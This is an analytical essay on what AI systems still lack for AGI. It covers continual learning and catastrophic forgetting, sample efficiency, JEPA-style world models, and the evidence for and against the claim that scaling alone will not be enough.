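The self-rewriting agents change their harness but not the network's parameters, so the network learns nothing from the work it does. Several prominent researchers now consider the ability to learn this way the main thing AI lacks. Others point to the amount of data a network needs, or to the lack of a good world model, meaning an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. A forerunner of these concerns is the list of four missing breakthroughs that Stuart Russell published in 2019.

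### Russell's four breakthroughs

Russell argued in his book *Human Compatible* that better algorithms mattered more than faster hardware. He thought breakthroughs were necessary in language and common sense, cumulative learning of concepts and theories, discovering new actions, and managing one's own mental activity.

Russell used "discovering actions" to mean learning to plan at several levels of detail. In getAbstract's interview *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he called planning over long time scales the most important item. AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work takes tens of millions of decisions about muscles. People manage it because they think about "driving to work" and "staying in lane" as single actions. Such larger units shorten the search for a plan, as DreamCoder's library routines shortened its search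 for programs.

Progress has been clearest in language. The leading models can now carry out most of a project like the Bun port from instructions in ordinary English, so it is no longer fair to describe their understanding as brittle and often parrot-like, as Russell (2022) did for language models in *If We Succeed*. Physical common sense has lagged behind. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese survey of world models, reports that Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks language models make many mistakes about space, for example when a user uploads a map and asks about it.

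Systems have made more progress in managing their own thinking than in discovering actions. Language models can break a large goal into smaller ones, but they take most of these from human text, where people have already named them. GPT-6 Astra made up its own shorthand for moves in the ARC-AGI-3 games, a small example of the ability Russell wanted. The network's parameters do not retain such inventions after the game ends.

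Rohin Shah, who summarised the book for his newsletter on AI alignment, objected at the time that learning alone might produce powerful systems without Russell's breakthroughs. He was right about language, where developers reached today's models mainly by scaling up the transformer, which they already had in 2019, and adding reinforcement learning. Russell also predicted in 2022 that the field would return within a decade to systems based on logic and probability and built from separate parts with clear meanings. So far it has done so only in that large networks now write and call ordinary programs.

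The newer debate has taken up one item on the list, cumulative learning. During training, a model builds on what it has already learned, but it normally cannot keep doing so after its release.

### How a network forgets

Continual learning means learning from new experience after training without losing what was learned before. The obvious method is to keep training the network, but this can destroy old skills. Researchers identified this problem in the late 1980s and call it catastrophic forgetting.

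A network with two parameters is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the network computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and task A requires the input (1, 1) to give 1. Starting from zero, training raises both parameters to 0.5. Task B then requires the input (1, 0) to give 0. The network answers 0.5, so training lowers w₁ to 0. It leaves w₂ alone, because x₂ is zero and w₂ has no effect on the answer. The network now solves task B, but its answer on task A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

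The values w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 would solve both tasks, but training on B alone does not reach them because mistakes on A no longer add to the loss. Training does reach them if developers mix some examples of A with those of B. This is the usual remedy, though it requires developers to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

Another remedy freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) replaces a table of parameters W with W + AB, where A and B are much smaller tables. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, A has 8 columns and B has 8 rows, then W contains 16 million numbers and A and B together contain 64,000. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares LoRA to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for small changes but could not turn the book into a motorcycle repair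 manual.

Sources disagree about how badly large models forget. Transformer describes forgetting as sudden and complete, and as inevitable in modern language models as in early toy networks. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of large models, describes a gradual loss of particular abilities that is hard to detect. *Thomson*'s account is more plausible for careful updates, since developers routinely train released models further without ruining them. Gradual loss is still dangerous, because a developer who tests only the new skill may not notice it.

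### What happens when models learn in stages

Researchers measure forgetting by testing a model on every task after each stage of training. If a model scores 80% on accounting just after training on it and 50% after later training on biology, its backward transfer is −30 points. Researchers also measure forward transfer, which is how much earlier training helps with a task the model has not yet trained on.

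*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods in this way on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. One experiment gave the model 500 training examples on using software tools, then 500 on financial questions, then 500 on biology.

GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions without changing its parameters, raised the financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared after the biology stage. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It trains the model on the new task while penalising large departures from the answers the model gave before that stage.

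A second experiment tested whether models could update facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. Methods that resist forgetting had trouble because the model needed to drop the old answers. Reinforcement learning worked best, though it was sensitive to errors in the rewards. Continual learning therefore requires identifying which stored facts new information overturns, as well as protecting the others.

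*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that changing the prompt is not enough in most situations. This may be too pessimistic about stronger models, which make better use of instructions. Losing an old prompt is also easier to fix than losing old parameters, since a program could save the instructions for finance and reload them for financial questions.

Developers have also become better at adding new facts to the parameters. Inc. Russia describes Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology in which one language model writes articles, questions, and right and wrong answers about new events, and another trains on them. The researchers tested it on invented events set between 2030 and 2035, so that the answers could not already be in any model's training data. With Synapse, Llama 3.1 answered 73.67% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.32% for one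 of the best alternatives. But looking facts up in a database still worked better for exact numbers, such as the wind speed of an imaginary hurricane.

### Continual backpropagation

A network can also lose the ability to learn new things, whether or not it remembers the old ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta studied this loss of plasticity by training networks to tell two kinds of picture apart, then repeating this with new pairs for thousands of tasks. In one version, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves.

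Ordinary training starts from random parameters, which give the network a varied supply of features to build on. Long training uses up this variety. Some units stop responding to anything, and others come to duplicate one another. Continual backpropagation, which the group published in *Nature* in 2024, keeps renewing the supply. After each training step, it estimates how much each unit contributes:

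contribution = average size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing parameters.

It then resets the units that contribute least, typically about one in 10,000 per step, and gives them new random incoming parameters. Their outgoing parameters start at zero, so the new units don't affect the network's answers until training changes those parameters. The method also protects new units from being reset again for a time. With this method, networks continued to learn well through all 5,000 tasks.

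In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton claims that the ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The picture experiment does not show this, because it measured accuracy only on the current task. Sparing useful units may protect some old skills, but in the two-parameter example, training on task B changed w₁ even though it was useful for task A. The networks were also tiny compared with language models. The method is a new idea with a good result on plasticity, but its value at the largest scale is still unknown.

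### Memory outside the parameters

Companies mostly avoid the problem by having the harness keep new information in notes or a database. The model can use this information immediately, and people can read, correct or delete it.

Notes must fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. According to Transformer, several companies offer windows of one to two million tokens, and two million tokens is about 25 novels. A large window does not ensure that the model uses everything in it. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) cites tests in which models failed to use information in their context window, and *Memoir* (2026) cites a similar result for long conversation histories. However, most of the tests behind these claims date from 2024, so they are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

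### Networks that change while in use

Test-time training, which ARC contestants used to adapt to individual puzzles, can also serve as a memory. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) illustrates it with a transformer from which the researchers have removed attention, so that it can see only the latest token. After each new token, the model takes one ordinary training step:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁),

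where W stands for the parameters, ℓₜ for the loss on the new token, and η for the size of the step. The model cannot look back at a document, but the document has changed its parameters and so affects later predictions.

With the full method, which keeps some attention, a 3-billion-parameter model improved with longer documents about as much as an ordinary transformer did. It was 2.7 times as fast on 128,000 tokens, but much worse at finding a particular detail in a long text. This is an expected result of compression, since the model no longer has the exact words.

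Google's Titans (December 2024) adds a small memory network that changes its parameters most when the input is surprising. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the memory reduced the information lost by cutting long inputs into pieces. But the memory did not produce meaningful learning when the main network stayed frozen, perhaps because the main network had never learned to use a changing memory.

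A later Google design tries to bridge short-term and long-term memory. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare a language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the present moment but cannot form new lasting memories. In a transformer, attention responds to every new token, while the parameters that store most long-term knowledge do not change after training. Their design, Hope, adds several memories that change at speeds between these extremes. The faster ones soon lose what they have learned, but can sometimes recover it from the slower ones, which keep it longer. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results on learning new languages and on questions about new texts, but present Hope as a proof of concept.

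Most test-time methods also discard the changed parameters when they move on to the next document, so they are alternatives to a long context window and do not let a model build up skill over months of work.

### Whether AGI needs continual learning

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data, which comes from people using their models. Only this data can show how an organisation really works and which mistakes a model tends to make there. He estimates that AI companies use 30% to 50% of their computing power to run models, and almost none of this work improves the models. He compares such a model to a brilliant graduate student who has studied thousands of cases but has never had an internship.

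Jerry Tworek, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI before leaving, makes a related complaint in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. He says that a model has no good way to update its knowledge after failing, and that he would not call a system AGI unless it could work its way out of difficulties.

Sutton goes further and thinks "continual learning" is an odd phrase, because all learning is continual and only recent AI treats learning as a special phase. His "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and must keep updating its approximations. He estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience.

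The big world hypothesis is a good argument that any fixed model will go out of date, but it does not show how quickly the parameters must change. A company could retrain its model every few months and have it use notes in between, much as a doctor relies on reference books between training courses.

Patel himself sets out the main objection to his case, which is that a long enough context might make learning in the parameters unnecessary. New employees often need about six months to become useful, so a model could keep six months of experience in its context. Six months contain roughly 1,000 working hours. At 150 spoken words a minute, that is 9 million words or about 12 million tokens, only six times as many as fit in a window of two million. But ordinary attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so six times the length takes about 36 times as much computation. Images and video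 would fill the window much faster.

Patel replies that a context can't keep growing with every new user and task, and that whatever the model learns in context is lost unless it is stored in the parameters. He also thinks compression helps people generalise, because they forget details and keep the pattern, and this is his strongest point. A model with perfect recall of 500 sales calls still has to work out what made the good ones succeed, and without a lasting summary it must do so again for every new call. The model can write such a summary itself, though the summary may not capture skills that are hard to put into words.

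Freezing the parameters also has advantages. Transformer notes that if a model learned from every conversation, malicious users could teach it to be racist. Safety tests would also be less informative, since the model might change after passing them.

People in the industry disagree about how hard continual learning is to achieve. According to Transformer, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in August 2025 that it might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. By late 2026, no widely used model was known to learn new skills from everyday use by updating its parameters. In an experiment described in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a model edited its own parameters and scored 6.6 points higher on mathematics problems, but each session started again from the original model.

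Adding a checked list of new facts to a system is now mostly an engineering problem, and lengthening its context is largely a matter of scale and engineering. The conceptual gap is in learning from unsorted experience. Nobody has a general rule for deciding which parts of a month's work a system should keep, which it should turn into a skill and which old beliefs it should give up. DreamCoder had a precise rule for what to add to its library, but the rule applied only to short programs that a computer could check. An AGI may not need a perfect rule if good notes and regular retraining work well enough.

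### Learning from little data

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people, and that he considered this the most fundamental problem. He compared a model to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice, and said that a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours would probably have the better career.

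Sutskever takes people's ability to learn mathematics and programming quickly as a sign that they have a better general method of learning than AI models, since evolution had no time to prepare them for either subject. He accepts that evolution gives people a head start in seeing and moving, which our ancestors did for hundreds of millions of years. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes his conclusion that AI has returned to an "age of research", now with bigger computers.

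Estimates of the gap range from a thousandfold to a millionfold. Russell wrote in 2022 that language systems process thousands of times more text than any person has ever read. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who run a competition called BabyLM, estimate that children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words and that large models typically use 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Patel says models are a millionth as sample-efficient as humans, but gives no source.

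All these ratios have the same weakness, because they compare how much data each learner receives, not how much it needs for the same skill. A large model also learns dozens of languages, the basics of law and medicine, and a lot of trivia. In the first BabyLM competition, the best networks trained on 100 million words did better on some language tests than models trained on trillions. Better training methods can therefore close part of the gap, at least for grammar.

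The ratio also depends on what counts as data. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes. That comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes,

about as much as 30 trillion tokens of text. By this count there is hardly any gap. But most of what a child sees repeats what was there a moment earlier, and children born blind learn to speak and reason well without any of it. Counting bytes therefore exaggerates how much useful information the child receives.

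Another popular comparison is between human drivers and self-driving cars. An article in Transformer compares the 50 hours of supervised practice that Florida required of the article's author with the more than 200 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the ratio would be about 130,000 to 1. However, Waymo's cars drove many of those miles while carrying passengers, after they had already learned to drive. A teenager also starts with about 16 years of practice at seeing and moving, and is still a beginner after 50 hours of driving.

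These weaknesses make any single figure unreliable, but the gap remains. A person new to a field can often learn from a few dozen cases, whereas reinforcement learning usually needs many more attempts to update a model's parameters enough for a comparable improvement.

The practical reply is that this may not matter, because a company trains a model once and everyone uses the result, whereas a medical school has to train every doctor separately. If training costs $1 billion and the model has a billion users, that is $1 per user. Users benefit from efficiency within a task, and models have improved quickly at that. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on most levels.

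Sharing the cost helps only if the data exist. Patel argues that models improve fastest in work that is "grindable", where thousands of copies can try the same task from the same starting point. A coding task can run in a thousand identical containers, but a thousand copies of a model can't practise buying things on Amazon's website, because Amazon would block them. Developers can build imitation websites, but not a faithful imitation of an election campaign or a new company, where the result arrives years later and nobody can rerun events with one decision changed. The United States has held only 60 presidential elections, so a learner that needs 10,000 examples would not have enough, whatever its budget.

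Companies are betting that skills from millions of repeatable tasks will carry over to such cases. If they do, the remaining problem is scale; otherwise, the field will need a learner with a better inductive bias, which would be a conceptual advance. Amodei has remarked that models may do worse with longer contexts than they had in training, and Patel sees this as a warning. It is only a hint, because handling a longer text and learning an unfamiliar trade are different problems. A better test would be to give a model and human beginners the same few dozen cases from a field missing from the training data, then compare how they do on new cases.

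### Predicting without drawing every pixel

LeCun's main proposal is a different way to learn a world model. The idea that people have such a model goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that the mind contains a small-scale model of reality that it can use to try out actions. LeCun argued in a 2022 paper that machines also need one to plan. He left Meta in 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised more than $1 billion, as 蒋 reports.

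A language model can give every possible next token a probability because there are only about 100,000 kinds of token, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. The simplest alternative is to predict each pixel's value and penalise the squared error. Suppose a pixel in some rustling leaves is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). The best prediction is grey (0.5), and the error is 0.25 however much the network learns about leaves. Modern video generators avoid the grey by sampling one plausible outcome, but they still have to model details that rarely matter.

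LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary of the missing part. Let x be the part of the video the network can see and y the hidden part. The two losses are then

- generating pixels: the distance between y and G(x)
- JEPA: the distance between E(y) and P(E(x)),

where G draws the missing picture, E turns video into a list of numbers that describes it, and P predicts the description of the hidden part. Since E also learns, it can leave out the leaves and keep the ball rolling in front of them.

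The network could make its predictions perfect but useless by giving every video the same description, so JEPA systems need some protection against this. Meta's V-JEPA 2 computes the description of the hidden part with a second copy of E that changes only slowly, which makes it harder for the two copies to converge on a trivial answer. Ensuring that E keeps the details that matter is more difficult. For example, a description that leaves out the texture of a road might also leave out the ice on it. In the article behind 蒋's survey, Randall Balestriero of Brown University, who has worked on JEPA with LeCun, says the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the extracted information is useful.

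### V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4

Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta presented V-JEPA 2 in June 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms, so that it could predict the effects of movements. To control a robot, the system starts with a picture of the desired result. It predicts a description of the result of each of many possible movements and picks the movement whose description is closest to that of the picture. The robot carries out that movement, and the system plans again.

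In laboratories that did not appear in the training data, the robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video. V-JEPA 2 planned each movement in 16 seconds and moved the cup successfully in 80% of these trials, while Cosmos took 4 minutes per movement and never moved the cup successfully. The comparison favours prediction without pixels, though Cosmos was so slow that the researchers let it consider only a tenth as many movements. For tasks with several stages, V-JEPA 2 needed people to supply pictures of the intermediate goals.

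Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, from September 2025, learns from pixels. Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained it on about 2,500 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft, then let it practise inside its own predictions without playing the real game. Getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and every game has a new random landscape. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, one of the later steps, in 29% of games and reached a diamond in 0.7%. The recordings of human players were demonstrations, contrary to 蒋's claim that it needed none, and Dreamer 4's achievement was to improve on them through imagined practice.

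The two approaches are closer than the dispute suggests. Dreamer 4 first compresses each frame and makes its predictions in the compressed form. The main difference is that Dreamer 4, unlike V-JEPA 2, must be able to reconstruct the picture. The results do not show which approach is better in general, because robots and games are such different tests.

### Whether language models have world models

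LeCun believes that scaling up language models will not lead to human-level AI, partly because they learn from descriptions of the world. But a network could still build a model of what the descriptions refer to. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to fit the new position, so the network was using its representation of the board to make predictions.

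In a less reassuring 2024 study, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models gave valid routes between new pairs of places nearly 100% of the time, which suggests that they had learned the map, but their answers were inconsistent. When two journeys reach the same corner on the way to the same destination, the same onward routes should be possible from both, yet the models often accepted a route after one journey and rejected it after the other. The map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' answers included nonexistent streets that ran over other streets at impossible angles.

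Because the map was faulty, detours at only 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes to about two thirds. Models trained on random journeys, which cover little-used streets as well as the quickest routes, handled detours much better. The weakness therefore came partly from the training data and was not inherent to transformers.

In a 2025 follow-up study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, and looked for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's law of gravity is the same for every solar system. The model had instead learned shortcuts that were good enough to predict orbits, and the formulas that matched its answers were strange and differed from one sample to another.

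These studies show that accurate prediction does not guarantee a coherent world model. They are weaker evidence about the leading language models, because the transformers they tested were small and trained on only one kind of data. Large models can also build an explicit world model when a task requires one. Astra, for instance, wrote a program to check its predictions in an ARC-AGI-3 game. Such a program works when the rules are simple enough to write down, and that is easier to do for a game than for a physical task like folding laundry.

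For robots, Hafner thinks the basic framework already exists and needs only more data, computing power and refinement. The results so far support him on short tasks. But he also points out that world models predict the next moment, while people often skip ahead to the end of a whole activity. Someone planning a holiday imagines the flight and the hotel without imagining each step to the airport. This is Russell's problem of discovering actions, and neither V-JEPA 2's human-supplied intermediate goals nor Dreamer 4's step-by-step practice solves it. Language models partly solve it by using people's words for activities. No one yet knows whether a system can find equally useful units of activity for itself where people have no words for them.

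## The argument that new concepts are needed, premise by premise

People who doubt that present methods will soon lead to AGI usually rely on an argument with four premises:

1. AGI requires abilities that current systems lack.
2. More computing power, data and engineering will not supply those abilities.
3. Whatever these cannot supply requires a new concept.
4. Finding that concept will take people a long time.

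Premises 1 to 3 together imply that AGI needs a new concept. With premise 4, they also imply that AGI is far off. Each conclusion depends on several premises, so moderate doubts add up. Someone who is 80% confident in each premise, assuming the ones before it are true, should be 0.8³ ≈ 51% confident that the argument shows a new concept is needed and 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% confident that it shows AGI is far off. AGI could still be far off for other reasons, such as a shortage of money or electricity.

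Sarah Constantin gave a clear early version of the argument in *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* (2017). She wrote that if strong AI arrived within about a hundred years, it would be because of a conceptual breakthrough, not just bigger and slightly modified deep learning. She counted neural networks and backpropagation as major breakthroughs and designs such as the LSTM as minor ones, and she thought AGI was very unlikely to arrive without at least a minor one. She was right that the field was not finished, but the next important idea came less than four months later, when Google researchers published the transformer.

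### Does AGI require abilities that current systems lack?

AI models still lack some abilities that nearly every job demands. New employees, for example, improve over months of work in a way that released models do not. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists this ability, continual learning, along with hierarchical planning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. None of the six is fully solved, but the post's claim that language models have made no progress on any of them is too strong, given how efficiently GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games.

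Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, makes a different complaint, that current models carry "anthropogenic debt". People choose the problem, structure it, design the network and collect the training data, leaving the model only simple computations such as gradient descent, which adjusts its parameters in small steps during training. On this view, a model that scores well on a benchmark gets credit for work that people did. AlphaEvolve fits this description well, because its users have to write the function that scores its programs. ARC-AGI-3 fits less well, because players aren't told the goal, though people did design the games with definite goals. People would also struggle to meet Roitblat's standard, since scientists get most of their problems, instruments and training from others.

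A more general objection is that AGI may need only the results that people get from the missing ability, not the ability itself. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a catalogue of published arguments compiled around 2019, points out that one can dispute either that a capacity is necessary or that current methods cannot produce it. For instance, a system might be able to keep good notes instead of learning by updating its parameters. AI Impacts leaves out arguments about inner features such as consciousness, because a system that performed as well as people would change the world whether or not it had those features.

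Premise 1 therefore depends on the definition of AGI. Under a performance standard such as McCarthy's, it holds if there is a task that people can do and the systems can't. Such tasks are still easy to find, especially in work with physical objects and in jobs that last for months, so this is the best supported of the four premises.

### Can more computing power, data and engineering supply them?

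Richard Sutton's short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the classic case against premise 2. Sutton described a pattern that had recurred for decades. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Progress then slows, and a more general method that can use much more computation overtakes them. In chess, programs built around human ideas of strategy lost to the deep search that beat the world champion in 1997, and in speech recognition, statistical systems overtook those that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton found the same pattern in Go and computer vision, and concluded that researchers should concentrate on search and learning, two kinds of method that keep improving as computers get cheaper.

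Sutton's essay does not show that AI needs no new ideas, though people often cite it as if it did. Game-tree search and the statistical models used for speech were ideas too. Sutton's advice is about which ideas to look for, and he thinks language models lack most of what intelligence requires.

Forecasts that progress has since overtaken are more direct evidence. AI Impacts' catalogue includes the argument that AI had made too little progress on tasks researchers had set decades earlier, such as answering open-ended questions and handling objects with a robot arm. Language models now answer open-ended questions well, but robots are still clumsy at handling objects.

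The catalogue also cites 2017 work by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni on compositionality, the ability to combine known parts in new ways. They trained networks to turn commands into actions, but a network that had learned "walk twice", "run twice" and "jump" usually failed on "jump twice". In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google showed a language model only 14 examples and got it to carry out at least 99% of such commands by having it first break each one into simpler commands.

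Constantin doubted that networks would learn concepts rather than groups of similar-looking images. She asked how anyone could be sure that a program that learned what "men" are from pictures of 64 by 64 pixels would have the same concept of "men" in pictures of 128 by 128. She thought that people would have to understand how concepts work before they could train a machine to learn them. She compared hoping for intelligence "by accident" from very large networks to hoping to find a cure for cancer by accident in a huge pile of biological data.

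She argued in part that neural networks are simplified Bayesian models. Since nobody knew a coherent, general way to handle general statements with Bayesian networks, she reasoned, nobody knew how to do so with neural networks either. But training can find a method that nobody knows how to write down. Networks now recognise people in pictures of many sizes, for example, and nobody designed the Othello network's representation of the board.

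Some doubts became outdated within months. In spring 2025, Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that benchmark scores had plateaued and that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had never appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and by the following summer general-purpose models had nearly solved ARC-AGI-2.

Two cautions apply to this record. First, optimists have been wrong at least as often. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom AI Impacts quotes, concluded in 2010 that every path to AI had so far proved surprisingly hard. Second, the methods changed as AI overtook the sceptics' predictions. Developers reached the systems of 2026 by switching to the transformer and later adding reinforcement learning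 on chains of reasoning, rather than by enlarging the systems of early 2017. A sceptic who said in 2017 that the methods of the day would not scale to present abilities may well have been right.

### Signs of limits

Returns to scale diminish steeply by one measure. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss fell roughly in proportion to

(compute)^(−0.05).

Ten times as much compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, puts the growth in training compute for leading models at four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At that rate a millionfold increase would take 8 to 10 years, and it might need more chips, money and electricity than will be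 available. However, a small fall in loss can go with a large gain in ability, so the formula does not settle the matter.

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people had already worked out precise abstractions. In fields without such abstractions, they say, the current approach generalises poorly. They propose writing the abstractions down, for instance as networks of medical facts, and using them to train small expert models. They also describe shortages of energy and good data.

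The pattern Belova and colleagues describe has another explanation. In mathematics and programming, a computer can also check answers easily, which gives reinforcement learning the rewards it needs. If this checking matters more than the abstractions, progress in other fields might require only better ways to judge answers, whereas their diagnosis would favour a new way of learning abstractions.

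Stuart Russell, who helped to organise a 2025 survey of AI researchers, told Live Science that current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, which pass each input through a fixed series of layers without looping back. He argues that some concepts have short definitions only if a program can repeat a step. For example, a program can check whether two Go stones belong to the same group by moving between adjacent stones of the same colour until it reaches the second stone or has none left to check. A circuit without loops must be larger to handle longer chains of stones, so it tends to learn an approximation that fails in some cases.

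Russell's evidence was that ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs. In 2023 a strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program, which repeatedly failed to detect that he was surrounding a large ring of its stones. This weakness is closely related to one McCarthy described, that Go programs could not analyse a position in parts.

But a reasoning model makes many passes through its circuit and reads back the steps it writes, which gives it a loop. It can also write an ordinary program. Russell's argument therefore applies to each token the model produces and much less to the whole system.

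Premise 2 has held up poorly wherever developers could generate many examples and score the results, but it remains plausible for work in which results are rare or slow to arrive.

### What the AAAI survey asked

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), the field's main scientific society, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Sceptics cite this figure more often than any other. The survey was part of a report on the future of AI research and included 475 people, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students.

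Respondents chose which topics to answer, so this percentage represents fewer people than it appears to. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI in physical bodies. If the share for AGI fell in the same range, the 76% represents between about 110 and 200 people, compared with 361 if everyone had answered. People who choose a topic may also hold stronger views on it than those who skip it.

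The wording is also ambiguous. "Current approaches" in the winter of 2024–25 may or may not have included reinforcement learning on reasoning, which had been public for only a few months. Respondents could have answered "unlikely" whether they expected AGI to come from language models combined with search and a good memory or from a complete replacement for neural networks. The question also didn't cover how long the alternative would take.

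Newspapers and websites made the result sound firmer. Live Science changed "current AI approaches" to large language models and called them a "dead end" in its headline. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* went further, because a researcher who gives scaling a 30% chance would call success unlikely but might still consider it the most promising path.

The same AAAI report is less pessimistic in other places. Its chapter on embodied AI says nobody can yet build a physical agent with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, but suggests that researchers may already have some or most of the building blocks, and identifies no intrinsic obstacles so far. The chapter on reasoning lists whether further breakthroughs are needed as an open question. Of the respondents to the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have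 to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. That looks doubtful now that language models have come so far with symbolic tools in a supporting role.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is less sceptical than most of the respondents. In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said the chances were about even that AGI would need new ideas rather than just more scaling of existing ones. He also gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. So someone can think it quite likely that an idea is missing and still expect people to find it soon.

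### Must the rest come from a new concept?

Studies that divide past progress between computing power and algorithms provide some support for premise 3. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that, over ten years, computing power contributed about 7 factors of ten and algorithms at least 4. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore supplied at least 4/11 of the progress, or 36%. From their own experiments, Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the algorithmic gain they could explain to one large idea, the transformer, and much less to a long list of small improvements.

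The shares are hard to separate because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The idea contributed so much only because companies bought the compute, which in turn contributed more because of the idea. These studies also measure how much compute different methods need to reach the same loss. Premise 3 is about abilities that the old method would not produce with any amount of compute, and such a measurement does not detect them.

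Premise 3 is weak mainly because it leaves out combinations of known methods, which produced both reasoning models and AlphaEvolve. Some critics of scaling propose such combinations themselves. *Beyond big models*, an article by Brodsky published by IBM, reports a design described by Francesca Rossi, who works at IBM and led the AAAI study. In this design, a language model proposes an answer and a symbolic program checks that it makes sense. Rossi also notes that models could solve olympiad problems yet still fail at simple arithmetic. A harness with a calculator fixes most of those arithmetic failures and requires no new concept.

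Chang (2026) turns this into a general position in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*. He accepts that language models alone are not enough, but thinks critics have misidentified the bottleneck. In his view, the models already hold the necessary patterns but lack a layer that selects the relevant ones, checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, keeps track of earlier commitments, and determines when to answer, revise or refuse.

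As evidence that models can contain patterns they don't use, he reports that two examples are enough to make leading models treat a minus sign as a plus and answer 11 to "8 − 3". When the examples fit more than one rule, the models disagree. For instance, "33 − 27 = 60" fits both addition and ten times the difference, and on one such problem, "15 − 8", some models answered 23 and others 70. This shows how strongly a prompt can redirect a model, but it is weak evidence that coordination is all that AGI lacks, since the models already knew how to carry out the operations involved.

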